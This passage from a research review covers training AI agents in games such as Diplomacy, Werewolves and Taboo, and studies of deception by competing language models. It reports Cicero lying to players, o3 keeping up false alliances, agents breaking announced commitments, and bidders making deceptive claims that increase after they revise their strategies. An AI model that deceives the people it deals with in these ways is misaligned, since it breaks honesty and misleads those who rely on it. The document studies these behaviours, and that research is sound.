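The no-press tournament had 200 games, each with six people and one program. The 62 human participants ranged from beginners to experts and knew that each game included a program, but not which player it was. Four programs played 50 games each: two versions of Diplodocus trained with different penalties, DORA, and BRBot, which was trained only to find the best reply to players that imitate people.

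| Player | Rank by rating, out of 43 | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 4 |
| Highest-rated person | 2 | 25% | 6 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 4 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 4 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 3 |

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the standard errors are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to attribute to chance. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. All three judged a Diplodocus agent the strongest and chose one as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

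DORA's 13 percent is close to an even share, so it did about as well as an average participant. That is still a poor result for a program that beats top players when there is nobody to cooperate with.

Starting from human play is not enough unless training also penalizes the agent for moving away from it. In a separate test against a pool of other programs, the two Diplodocus agents scored 28 and 29 percent. An agent that started from human games and then trained by self-play without this penalty scored 15 percent, little better than DORA's 13, and its moves became less like human ones during training. A language model that starts from human text and then trains for a long time against its own copies might drift in the same way.

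Diplodocus never played with people during training. Its anchor came from stored human games, which made up for part of what self-play lacked and were enough to make it a good partner for strangers. Recordings therefore seem able to partly replace one of the conditions for an interactive history, meeting others who are not copies, at least where the strangers behave much like the people on record.

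### Cicero: messages tied to planned moves

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, plays the full game, including the conversation between players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes its two parts, one that plans moves and one that writes messages. An "intent", a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it is addressing, connects them.

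1. Cicero uses piKL to predict what every player will do, given the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chooses its own orders as a good reply to those predictions, with a small penalty for departing from what a person would do after the same conversations.
3. It looks at the orders that the other player is likely to accept and picks those that would help Cicero most. These and its own orders make up the intent.
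4. A language model writes a message to fit the intent.
5. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent, or would lower Cicero's expected result.

Cicero recalculates all this whenever it sends or receives a message. In one example, Cicero played France and proposed a truce to England. When England accepted, Cicero predicted an 85 percent chance that England would withdraw, and it pulled back its own fleet. When England instead sent a hostile reply, Cicero put the chance of an attack at about 90 percent and used the fleet to attack first. Cicero does not agree to every request, though. When England accepted on condition that Cicero leave two provinces empty, it kept its armies there because leaving would have made it too vulnerable.

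To train the language model to tie messages to plans, the researchers needed to know the plan behind each human message, which the game records didn't include. They trained another model to infer the plans, using only conversations in which the players seemed to have told the truth about their orders. Experts judged 93 percent of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76 percent for a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board.

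The 2.7-billion-parameter language model was trained on internet text and then on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games. The anchor policy also came from human games. Cicero learned through self-play to evaluate positions and find strong moves, while piKL kept its play close to the human anchor. This self-play didn't include conversations because simulating them would have taken too much computation.

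Interactive training therefore shaped Cicero's moves but not how it writes messages. Training never rewarded it for a lie that had worked. The last filter comes closest, since it compares messages by their expected results, but it selects among imitations of human messages and doesn't change the model that writes them.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league with five-minute negotiations. Its average score was 25.8 percent, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4 percent. It ranked in the top 10 percent of players who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The players did not know that one of their opponents was a program, and nothing in their messages during the games suggested they had noticed.

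Cicero modeled the effect of its messages only on the current turn, so it did not calculate how a broken promise might affect an alliance ten turns later. This is a major difference from social animals that remember who has cheated them.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In a Reddit Q&A, Meta's team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero sometimes breaks an agreement because its plans have changed, but does not intentionally lie to an opponent. This follows from the design, because each message reflects Cicero's plan when it is sent, and that plan may change with the next message.

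Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, read the game transcripts and disagreed. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that the two of them were ready to attack. A change of plan cannot explain this, because the agreement with Germany came first. In another case, Cicero went offline for ten minutes when its computers failed. When a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

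Both cases probably come from gaps in the link between messages and plans. An intent covers only the moves of Cicero and the player it is talking to. It largely leaves out a promise about what Cicero would do if somebody else attacked, so a filter that checks messages against intents could miss the deception. The filter for expected results also favours concealment, since telling England about an attack would make the attack less likely to succeed. The girlfriend excuse was most likely an imitation of how people excuse themselves online, because Cicero's planning concerned only the board. Park and colleagues point out that the excuse may still have helped by making Cicero seem human.

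Part of the disagreement is about what "deception" means. Meta's denial is about intention, whereas Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs of its own. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classifies Cicero by what it leads people to accept, and by either of these definitions Cicero deceived people. The paper attributes the deception to a game that penalises players for revealing hostile plans, and says that a review before the project began would not have flagged it.

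A handful of transcripts cannot establish how often Cicero deceived other players, or that it had become "a master of deception", as Park told Courthouse News. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 new games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, knowing that programs were taking part. The researchers used a parser to convert messages into planned moves so they could compare these with the players' final orders.

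| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Messages that the recipient thought were lies |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 0.8% | 14.4% |
| People to people | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| People to Cicero | 1.2% | Not applicable |

Cicero broke its promises about half as often as people broke theirs to one another, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. These rates are rough, because only about half of the broken commitments flagged by the method were real, and it missed vaguer deceptions such as a false offer of alliance. Still, they don't support the idea that Cicero lied more than its opponents, and they suggest that keeping promises is not enough to earn trust.

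People also lied more to Cicero, marking about 5 percent of their messages to it as deliberate lies, compared with about 2 percent of their messages to one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players thought Cicero would not hold a grudge. If so, its short memory for relationships was a weakness, because players can safely cheat someone who never retaliates.

Cicero was not especially persuasive either. When it suggested a move that a person had not planned, the person adopted it 11 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent when the suggestion came from another person. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, being able to exchange messages about moves added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, too few to distinguish from zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

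A copy of Cicero nevertheless won 20 of the 24 games with people. Copies held 59 percent of the seats, so one would often have won anyway, but they also finished with more centres on average than people did in each of the seven positions. Cicero's strength seems to have been mostly in tactics, which it learned by self-play.

Cicero's predictions can also help catch liars. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) compares the moves in a player's proposal with the moves Cicero expects that player to make, and treats a mismatch as a possible sign of deception.

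### Language models at the board

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, trained a general-purpose language model that outperformed Cicero at the no-press game with about 1.5 percent as much data, although they had to estimate Cicero's total from the computing it used. The model reads a description of the board in words and chooses an order for one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already chosen. With ten units, it makes ten choices among about 26 orders each, instead of one choice among about 140 trillion combinations.

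The language model learned this by imitation, not by competing. Its training examples came from games played by DipNet, an older program that imitates people, and a piKL search estimated the value of the moves. The model learned to copy these moves, giving more weight to the valuable ones, and no opponent adapted to it during training. Cicero's language model also learned by imitation, but this model's training data already included the results of strategic search.

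Other projects test language models without training them for the game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the full game, including negotiation, and evaluates 16 models. Models with 24 billion parameters could finish a game for about a dollar. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) runs each line-up with and without negotiation, which helps separate tactical skill from negotiating skill.

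The publication Every ran the best-known games in 2025, with seven models at a time playing one another. According to Xataka On, OpenAI's o3 kept up false alliances for more than 40 turns and told different players different versions of events. Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone, even when this meant certain defeat. All the models had learned from large amounts of human text, so training on text about treachery does not by itself make a model play treacherously.

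Such differences may depend heavily on the models' instructions, so they are not necessarily personality traits. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) cites evidence that changing the prompt can switch a model from cooperative to adversarial negotiating without retraining. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

*Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a version of Diplomacy set in ancient China, in which seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play rival states. Each copy has its own persona, based on historical and philosophical texts. But because they are all the same model, their games cannot show whether it could form an alliance with a player that had learned different conventions.

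## Language models trained in games: what they learn and what carries over

The language models that have played Diplomacy either learned from records of play or had no training for the game. In other experiments, researchers have a pretrained model play games and reward it for winning. The model has already learned from text, so its improvement measures what playing adds.

Some of that improvement has little to do with strategy. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, forfeited 121 of 160 board games because its moves were illegal or unreadable. After reinforcement learning on single moves, it forfeited none of 154, and its Elo rating rose from 1287 to 1525. It had also learned some strategy, since 77 percent of its moves in completed games were the best available. But nobody knows how well the untrained model would have played if it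 had followed the rules, so the higher rating reflects an unknown mix of strategy and rule-following.

### A word game against a copy

In Adversarial Taboo, an attacker knows a secret word and tries to get a defender to say it unwittingly. The defender wins by working out the word and announcing it, but loses if the guess is wrong. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) used this game to train two language models, LLaMA-2 (7 billion parameters) and Baichuan-2 (13 billion parameters).

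The models first imitated the winning side in games that GPT-4 had played against itself. Each model then played a frozen copy of itself, with secret words from the 50,000 most common in English, and learned from the winning side's moves. Cheng and colleagues repeated this for three rounds. They mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples so that the models would keep their general abilities. The scores below are averages over eight tests of reasoning and knowledge, none of which involves the game.

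| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 54.2 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.2 | 55.5 |
| Imitation, then ordinary examples | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.6 | 56.8 |

The third row is the best comparison for self-play because self-play also used the ordinary examples. Compared with that row, playing against a copy added about 1.4 points for one model and 1.0 for the other, or roughly two fifths of the total gain.

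Cheng and colleagues also tried self-play on two guessing games without an adversary, 20 Questions and Guess My City. Training on either game left LLaMA-2 slightly below its original score. Rivalry may explain the difference, but Cheng and colleagues suggest that Guess My City covers too few topics.

### Self-play compared with fixed opponents

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) skipped the imitation stage and had a single model play both sides of noughts and crosses, a very small form of poker and a simple negotiation game. The model received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

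In games like these, one side often has an advantage built into the rules, which training could mistake for skill. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average $b_{g,p}$ of how player $p$ does in game $g$, and reinforced the player's moves in proportion to

$$A = R - b_{g,p},$$

where $R$ is the result. Suppose that in noughts and crosses the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4. A win then counts as 0.6 for the first player but 1.4 for the second, and a draw is a small failure for the first and a small success for the second. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average on reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 percent.

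With the correction, self-play raised scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. It also did better than imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
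| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and they gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two already had that training and gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from skills that other training also teaches, such as working through a problem and giving the answer in the expected form.

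The results on games suggest the same. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the base model won 19 percent of its games on average and the self-play model won 60 percent, but an instruction-tuned model without this self-play won 58 percent. In Pig Dice, a game that was not part of training, the base model won 0.2 percent of its games, the self-play model 99.8 percent and the instruction-tuned model 97.6 percent. Such a large jump in a dice game probably comes more from making valid moves than from better strategy.

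Liu and colleagues think that the model's reasoning habits carried over from the games to mathematics. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72 percent of games and 71 percent of mathematical solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 percent of games but only 28 percent of solutions. These figures show the same habits in both settings, but they don't show that the games produced the habits in mathematics.

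Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that never changed. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. Against Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the models improved for a while and then levelled off, and they gained less on the reasoning tests than models trained by self-play.

Win rates during training would have suggested the opposite. The model that trained against Gemini went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5 percent, while the self-play model won about 51 or 52 percent against its version from 16 steps earlier. A steady win rate in self-play is not evidence of improvement, although Liu and colleagues treat it as a sign of continued learning. The outside tests therefore matter more.

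Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a sharper contrast in *MARSHAL*. They trained Qwen3-4B by self-play on noughts and crosses, a small version of poker and a simplified version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. Rewards came mainly from the game scores, with a small bonus for valid moves and penalties for invalid moves and long answers. For comparison, they trained one version of the model on noughts and crosses against a fixed expert program. The table gives scores for moving first and second, except in Hanabi, where the players share a score.

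| Opponent in training | Noughts and crosses | Connect Four (unseen) | Harder Hanabi (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 75 / 32 | 31 / 15 | 30 |
| Fixed expert | 88 / 42 | 20 / 6 | 12 |

Training against the fixed expert produced the better player of noughts and crosses but the worse player of the other two games. A model trained on small poker against a fixed expert did worse still, scoring exactly zero at all five other games, possibly because it could no longer make valid moves in them.

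Self-play training on all three games improved results by 28.7 percent on a larger poker game and 22.9 percent on the harder Hanabi. Yuan and colleagues then gave the model seven tests, mostly in mathematics. Its average score rose from 60.7 to 62.8 when it worked alone, from 72.5 to 76.0 when copies debated the answer, and from 79.1 to 82.2 when copies worked together. In the debates, failures such as ignoring what the other copy had written became less common.

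This fits the idea that games teach a model to deal with others, but the differences are small. When copies debated or worked together, the largest gain was 10 points on a 30-problem mathematics exam, or three more correct answers. The model gained 12 points on another mathematics test when it worked alone. The model trained only on poker did exactly as well in the cooperative system as the one trained only on Hanabi, although Yuan and colleagues report that training on a cooperative game helps most with cooperative work.

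### Hidden roles and a stronger opponent

Two-player games leave out much of social life, such as forming a majority or working out whom to trust. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses games in which most players try to find a hidden minority. In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves kill a player each night. Each day the survivors talk, then vote to execute someone. One of the four villagers, the Seer, can secretly check one player's identity each night.

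Their main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolves and two similar games, Undercover and Insider. The opponent was Gemma-3-27B, a much stronger model.

1. The model imitates the winners' turns in 292 games by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B.
2. It takes one seat in a new game. Frozen copies of the imitation-trained model are its teammates, and Gemma plays the other side.
3. It plays each starting position eight times, with a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing.
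4. Training makes its moves in the games it won more likely and its moves in the games it lost less likely, with a penalty for departing too far from the imitation-trained model.

The size of each adjustment depends on how unusual the result was. To calculate it, He and colleagues subtract the average reward of the eight games from each game's reward and divide by the standard deviation. If the model wins six of the eight, each win counts as 0.58 and each loss as −1.73. If it wins only two, each win counts as 1.73 and each loss as −0.58. If it wins all eight, it learns nothing from them.

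The opponent and teammates do not learn, so this is not self-play. He and colleagues tested the model on 360 games of the kinds it had trained on and 360 games of three other kinds (Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon). In these tests, the model played every seat on its side.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Wins in trained games | Wins in unseen games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| None, but with written advice | 41.7% | 42.8% |
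| Imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| Imitation, then 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| Imitation, then 240 steps of reinforcement learning | 85.6% | 44.7% |

GPT-5 wrote the advice after studying the untrained model's games. The advice added about 6 points on average across the six games, but the gain in unseen games was not statistically significant.

At 180 steps, imitation accounts for 23 of the 48 points gained in trained games, and reinforcement learning for about 24. In unseen games, imitation accounts for only 1 of the 16 points gained. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B is evidence against a general rule that imitation teaches particular games while reinforcement learning teaches something more general, because 13 of the 17 points it gained in unseen games came from imitation. For Qwen3-32B, imitation contributed 2.5 of the 10 points gained in unseen games.

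The improvement in unseen games also varied from run to run. He and colleagues chose the 180-step version because it did best in those games, so its 54.4 percent win rate there is somewhat optimistic. When they repeated the main run, the model again won 81 percent of the games it had trained on at 180 steps, but only 38 percent of unseen ones, slightly less than after imitation alone. Ten runs with a lighter version of the training ended with an average win rate of 46 percent in unseen games. About 6 points is therefore a safer estimate of the gain over imitation than 15.

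### What the model learned from Gemma

Players on the majority side learned to coordinate. In unseen games, the share of their votes cast against a hidden player rose from 47 percent after imitation to 64 percent after 180 steps. Seers in Werewolves became more likely to announce what they had found. All the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, compared with 15 after imitation, and they won 36 of those 37.

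Some of this coordination was crude. In one game, the Seer announced that two players were pushing to target Shirley. The other villagers repeated this almost word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. All four then voted out a werewolf. Repeating a teammate's speech works well when the teammates are copies that do the same, but the head-to-head tests included no teammates with other habits. DORA's results in Diplomacy suggest that the agents might do worse with such teammates.

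He and colleagues tested a new opponent, Qwen3.8-27B. The majority side's win rate over all six games rose from 41 to 57 percent against it, almost the same improvement as against Gemma. The hidden side's win rate rose from 52 to 74 percent against Gemma but stayed at 37.5 percent against Qwen. The hidden players also changed how they deceived others, and they had apparently learned what worked on Gemma.

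The skills carried over mainly to games similar to those used in training. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's Elo rating by 42 points in a tournament of 17 games. The gain came from games with hidden roles, with no significant change in bluffing games or games of broader social strategy.

With longer training, the model then lost some of the skills that had carried over. Between steps 180 and 240, it kept improving in the trained games, but its wins as a spy in Resistance fell from 52 to 27 out of 60. Spies win by secretly sabotaging missions, and the model had started to let missions succeed. In Chameleon, a hidden player who is caught can still win by guessing the secret word. At step 180, the model correctly guessed "rabbit". In the same game at step 240, it announced that it needed to eat some cheese and guessed "moo", which was its own clue. Baker and colleagues saw a similar loss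 in hide-and-seek, where agents in later stages could no longer count hidden boxes.

### Why the comparison with self-play is unsettled

He and colleagues also tried self-play, with one model playing both sides. After 40 training steps, it won 69 percent of its matches against Gemma, which it had never played against, in the games it had trained on. This was about the same as the main method at that point. In games it had not trained on, it won 43 percent. Near step 90, training collapsed and the model generated text until it ran out of space, and restarting did not fix the problem. Training against the fixed opponent never collapsed.

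This seems to contradict the other two experiments, in which fixed opponents did worse. But the collapse shows only that this form of self-play was unstable, and a stable version might still have improved the model. SPIRAL was also unstable until Liu and colleagues corrected for the players' roles. The fixed opponents differed too, since a language model playing three social games can behave in many more ways than an expert at noughts and crosses. Imitation and the penalty for moving away from it may also have helped, as they did in AlphaStar.

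Rewarding a model only for winning is not always enough to train it well. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) also trained models in one seat among fixed pretrained players, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at 0.88 but ended at 0.38. In the quest game Avalon it rose from 0.23 to 0.39, and in One Night Werewolf it hardly changed.

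Rewarding a model for working out which side each player was on improved results. In Avalon, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at this rose from about 55 to 78 percent. In Werewolf, training raised its score for identifying the wolves from 0.42 to 0.53 after one day of discussion, and from 0.34 to 0.75 after three days, because the model had become better at using evidence as it accumulated. When the reward depends only on who wins, a model can judge another player correctly and still go unrewarded because a teammate voted badly. The model trained by He and colleagues may have been less affected by this problem because it had first imitated winners.

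### Learning from peers who are not rivals

Social animals also learn by copying one another. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) tested whether language models benefit from doing the same when each works for its own reward. The models' weights stayed fixed, so everything they learned was in text.

In the first experiment, ten agents chose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown average payoffs. Before choosing, an agent could look at what another agent had picked and earned, but thinking about whom to copy used up part of its limited allowance of text. A simple algorithm earned more when it could see other agents' choices and payoffs. Three language models did not reliably earn more, and their earnings per unit of text fell by 30 to 52 percent, although the drop was statistically significant only for GPT-OSS-20B.

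The agents generally copied good choices. With GPT-OSS-20B, 93 percent of copied options were better than the best one the agent had found itself. But the agents converged on those options and stopped looking for others, and some spent so long deciding whom to copy that they reached their text limit before choosing. Jha and colleagues corrected each of these problems separately, but social learners still gained no reliable advantage.

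In the second experiment, groups of five agents wrote, revised and copied instructions for themselves, then were tested on how exactly they followed directions. At equal total cost, access to peers raised scores by 0.1 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.0 for GLM-5.3-Flash, but neither gain was statistically significant. By the end, the five GPT-OSS agents were typically using descendants of a single early revision, while agents working alone kept almost five separate lines. Copying helped more when Jha and colleagues spread it out. GLM agents that looked at a peer once in each quarter of the experiment finished 3.0 points above those working alone, with a standard error of 1.1.

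These agents may have stopped searching because they were not opponents, so a good option stayed good however many of them used it. Among rivals, a strategy that everyone copies gives someone a reason to look for a counter to it.

Written lessons may also be harder to use than trained habits. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) compared people with agents that learn from their own past games. It found that the agents stored sensible principles, such as checking for threats, but did not consistently apply them when choosing a move. This may be one reason GPT-5's advice helped Qwen3-4B so much less than training did.

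### Counter-strategies or only rising win rates

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that self-play can produce skills that fail when the opponents or rules change. They add that progress may be uneven because strategies cycle, and that tests against a fixed set of opponents can hide this. Most of the experiments above rely on such tests.

| Experiment | Opponents in training | Do the opponents learn? | Evidence about counter-strategies |
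|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Copies, renewed each round | Yes | Later defenders do better against attackers |
| Liu and colleagues | Current copies | Yes | Only win rates and outside tests |
| Yuan and colleagues | Current copies | Yes | Only game scores and outside tests |
| He and colleagues | A fixed, stronger model | No | None possible in the main experiment |

Cheng and colleagues came closest to the biologists' time-shift test by matching attackers and defenders from different rounds. Defenders kept getting better, which is consistent with escalation. But three rounds are very few, and a defender can improve without learning to counter any particular attack.

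A strategy can also change without an opponent forcing it. In He and colleagues' main run, hidden players sometimes echoed their opponents' speeches to blend in. The share of their speeches that did this rose from 2 to 45 percent and then fell to 3. The opponent, Gemma, learned nothing during the run, so the fall can't be explained by rivals learning to see through the trick, as it might be in an arms race.

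*GPT-Red* gives the clearest description of successive counter-strategies in trained language models. The attacking model found an approach, the defenders learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. Kumar and colleagues' Core War experiment also produced a series of programs that countered earlier champions, and champions from separate runs grew more alike in behavior, but only the programs adapted, not the language model.

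*GPT-Red* also comes closest to a full interactive history, because its attacker faced several different models that were learning at the same time. Qwen3-4B played against a different model that did not learn in one experiment, and against copies of itself that did learn in the others. None of the social games used opponents that were both different models and still learning.

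## Deception in language models that compete

Language models are trained on text that includes many accounts of lies, bluffs and broken promises, so they may mislead a rival even if nobody has trained them to compete. Competition could teach a model to deceive more, or it could simply prompt deception the model had already learned from that text. To tell which, we need to measure how often models deceive in games they have not been trained to play.

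### Broken promises in repeated games

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six classic games for ten rounds each. In one of these games, the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill equally. Each does best by ordering the expensive meal, whatever the others order. But if everyone orders it, each earns 2, instead of the 3 they would each earn if everyone ordered the cheap one.

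In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan for what it would do and what it would tell the others. The agents then announced their intended actions in turn. Finally, each privately chose an action, which did not have to match the one it had announced. After each round, the agents rated how much they trusted one another, and they saw these ratings when they planned the next round. The models' weights did not change, so the agents could learn only from notes such as these ratings.

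The table gives examples of how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model.

| Model | A low rate | A high rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons: overfishing ruins a lake) | 98.6% (El Farol: a bar is fun only if under half the group goes) |
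| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma: one player must pay or all lose) |

None of the three models was consistently honest or dishonest. In the conditions with the highest rates, more than 90 percent of the broken announcements followed a private plan to say one thing and do another. However, the planning prompt asked separately for the agent's action and its announcement, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect the computation behind the choice.

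Agents can break their announcements without being selfish. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, so they earned almost 3 each. The GPT agents broke their announcements about as often, but they announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, and earned 2 each.

Repeated competition by itself did not seem to encourage lying. Over the ten rounds, the rate of lying rose in only one of the 18 combinations of model and game, GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, and it fell steeply in several others. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round, 6 percent in the second, and between 12 and 28 percent afterwards.

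Agents sometimes became honest without cooperating. When one Claude agent joined four GPT agents in the Diner's Dilemma, both models at first announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one about 90 percent of the time. By the fourth round they truthfully announced the expensive meal, and they earned 2 a round throughout. Their lies gained them nothing, as in McNally and Jackson's model, where deceivers need trusting partners. Llama agents tended to act on what others announced, and a single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 a round while the Claude agents earned 2.62.

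Shi and colleagues warn against treating these rates as estimates for deployed systems, since they tested only three models in six games. They also note that the agents' adaptation may depend on the prompts and may not be real strategic learning.

### Evasive speech in Among Us

Measuring deception is harder in open conversation, where a speaker can mislead without stating anything false. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) simulated 1,100 text-based games of Among Us, each with four to eight players all running on Llama 3.2. Impostors secretly kill crewmates, who are trying to complete tasks. When a player reports a body or calls a meeting, the survivors talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject.

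Another model, Gemini, classified the players' statements. Of those it counted as deceptive, 91.2 percent were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads, 2.2 percent were outright falsehoods, and 0.7 percent were concealment. The rest were missing or unclassifiable. None of these types reliably predicted who won.

Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to suspicion, but games with more ejections also have more meetings, and so more speech of every kind. Equivocation was also the most common category for crewmates, who have no killings to hide, so some of it may be ordinary vagueness.

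Milkowski and Weninger acknowledge that they tested only one model and that an automatic classifier may miss nuances of intent. In a sample of 50 statements, Gemini agreed with human coders 86 percent of the time, more often than the two human coders agreed with each other.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents deceive more after learning from a competition. Two agents compete for a contract in each of 50 scenarios. In one, a clothing company wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges $6,500, so neither can honestly claim to meet both conditions.

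GPT-4o plays the client and sees only what the bidders say. A second copy of GPT-4o checks their claims against the facts and counts the deceptive claims. One of the bidders then revises its strategy.

1. It bids in a session of five rounds under its current instructions.
2. It reviews the session, including the rival's moves and the result, and works out why it won or lost.
3. It rewrites its own instructions for the next contest.

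The agent does this only once. Its weights never change, and its rival keeps the same strategy. The table shows the results when the prompt did not mention deception.

| Model | Win rate, before and after | Sessions with a deceptive claim | Turns with a deceptive claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
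| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |

The agents deceived the client in most sessions before they had learned anything from the contest. Revision then made deception more frequent within a session. When the prompt explicitly allowed deception, the agents initially deceived the client in 90 to 98 percent of sessions.

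The rise in win rates is harder to interpret. The client had instructions to choose one of the two bidders, but at the start both won so rarely that the client must usually have chosen neither. These starting figures come from contests in which each bidder made a single proposal. In longer debates, one of the two always won, even without revision. If Ying and colleagues tested the revised bidders in longer debates, some of the improvement may come from the change of format.

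They also compared three kinds of revision, using Gemini, Qwen and Kimi in ten scenarios where the prompt allowed lying. In the neutral version, the agent reflected freely. In the honesty-guided version, the prompt told it not to lie, because being caught would ruin its reputation. In the deception-guided version, the prompt encouraged it to deceive and to win by any means.

Gemini won every contest with honesty guidance, but about 40 percent of turns by agents given this guidance still contained a deceptive claim. Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 such claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after neutral revision. Ying and colleagues describe the higher count as greater rhetorical intensity, but by their own definition the measure counts deceptive claims. After deception-guided revision, Kimi won 90 percent of its contests and made 5.5 deceptive claims per session.

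Ying and colleagues also tested the strategies developed in one scenario on the other nine. Unrevised agents won 11 to 22 percent of these contests. Gemini and Qwen won all of them with deception-guided strategies. With its honesty-guided strategy, Qwen won 67 percent, which is lower than with deception but at least three times the rate for unrevised agents. All the scenarios involved bidding for a contract before the same kind of client, so the strategies were tested on new jobs but not in new kinds of social situation.

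Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", but they did not test whether honest newcomers could spread among deceivers. The experiment had one revision, a rival that stayed the same, and a client that never learned it had been cheated.

### When lying costs sales

Results differ when customers can respond to lies. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had language models write product listings as competing merchants. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features in 63 to 80 percent of listings, despite instructions to be honest.

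Yang and colleagues then gave the merchants a reputation that fell when customers complained, and a lower reputation reduced sales. Each time a merchant's reputation fell, they also asked it, in a short note, to reconsider anything that might have caused the drop. The merchants then invented far fewer features, while those whose reputation stayed high whatever they wrote kept inventing them. The weights did not change here either, so the merchants had adapted to a penalty without acquiring a lasting habit of honesty.

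Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, found that sellers running on GPT-4o misrepresented quality when only customer ratings kept them in check. Deception fell when sellers could back a claim with a deposit that a cheated buyer could collect. Suppose a good product costs $C_H$ to make and a poor one $C_L$, and both sell at the same price if the seller advertises them as good. With a deposit $E$ and a probability $q$ that the buyer challenges a false claim, lying is profitable only if

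$$C_H - C_L > qE.$$

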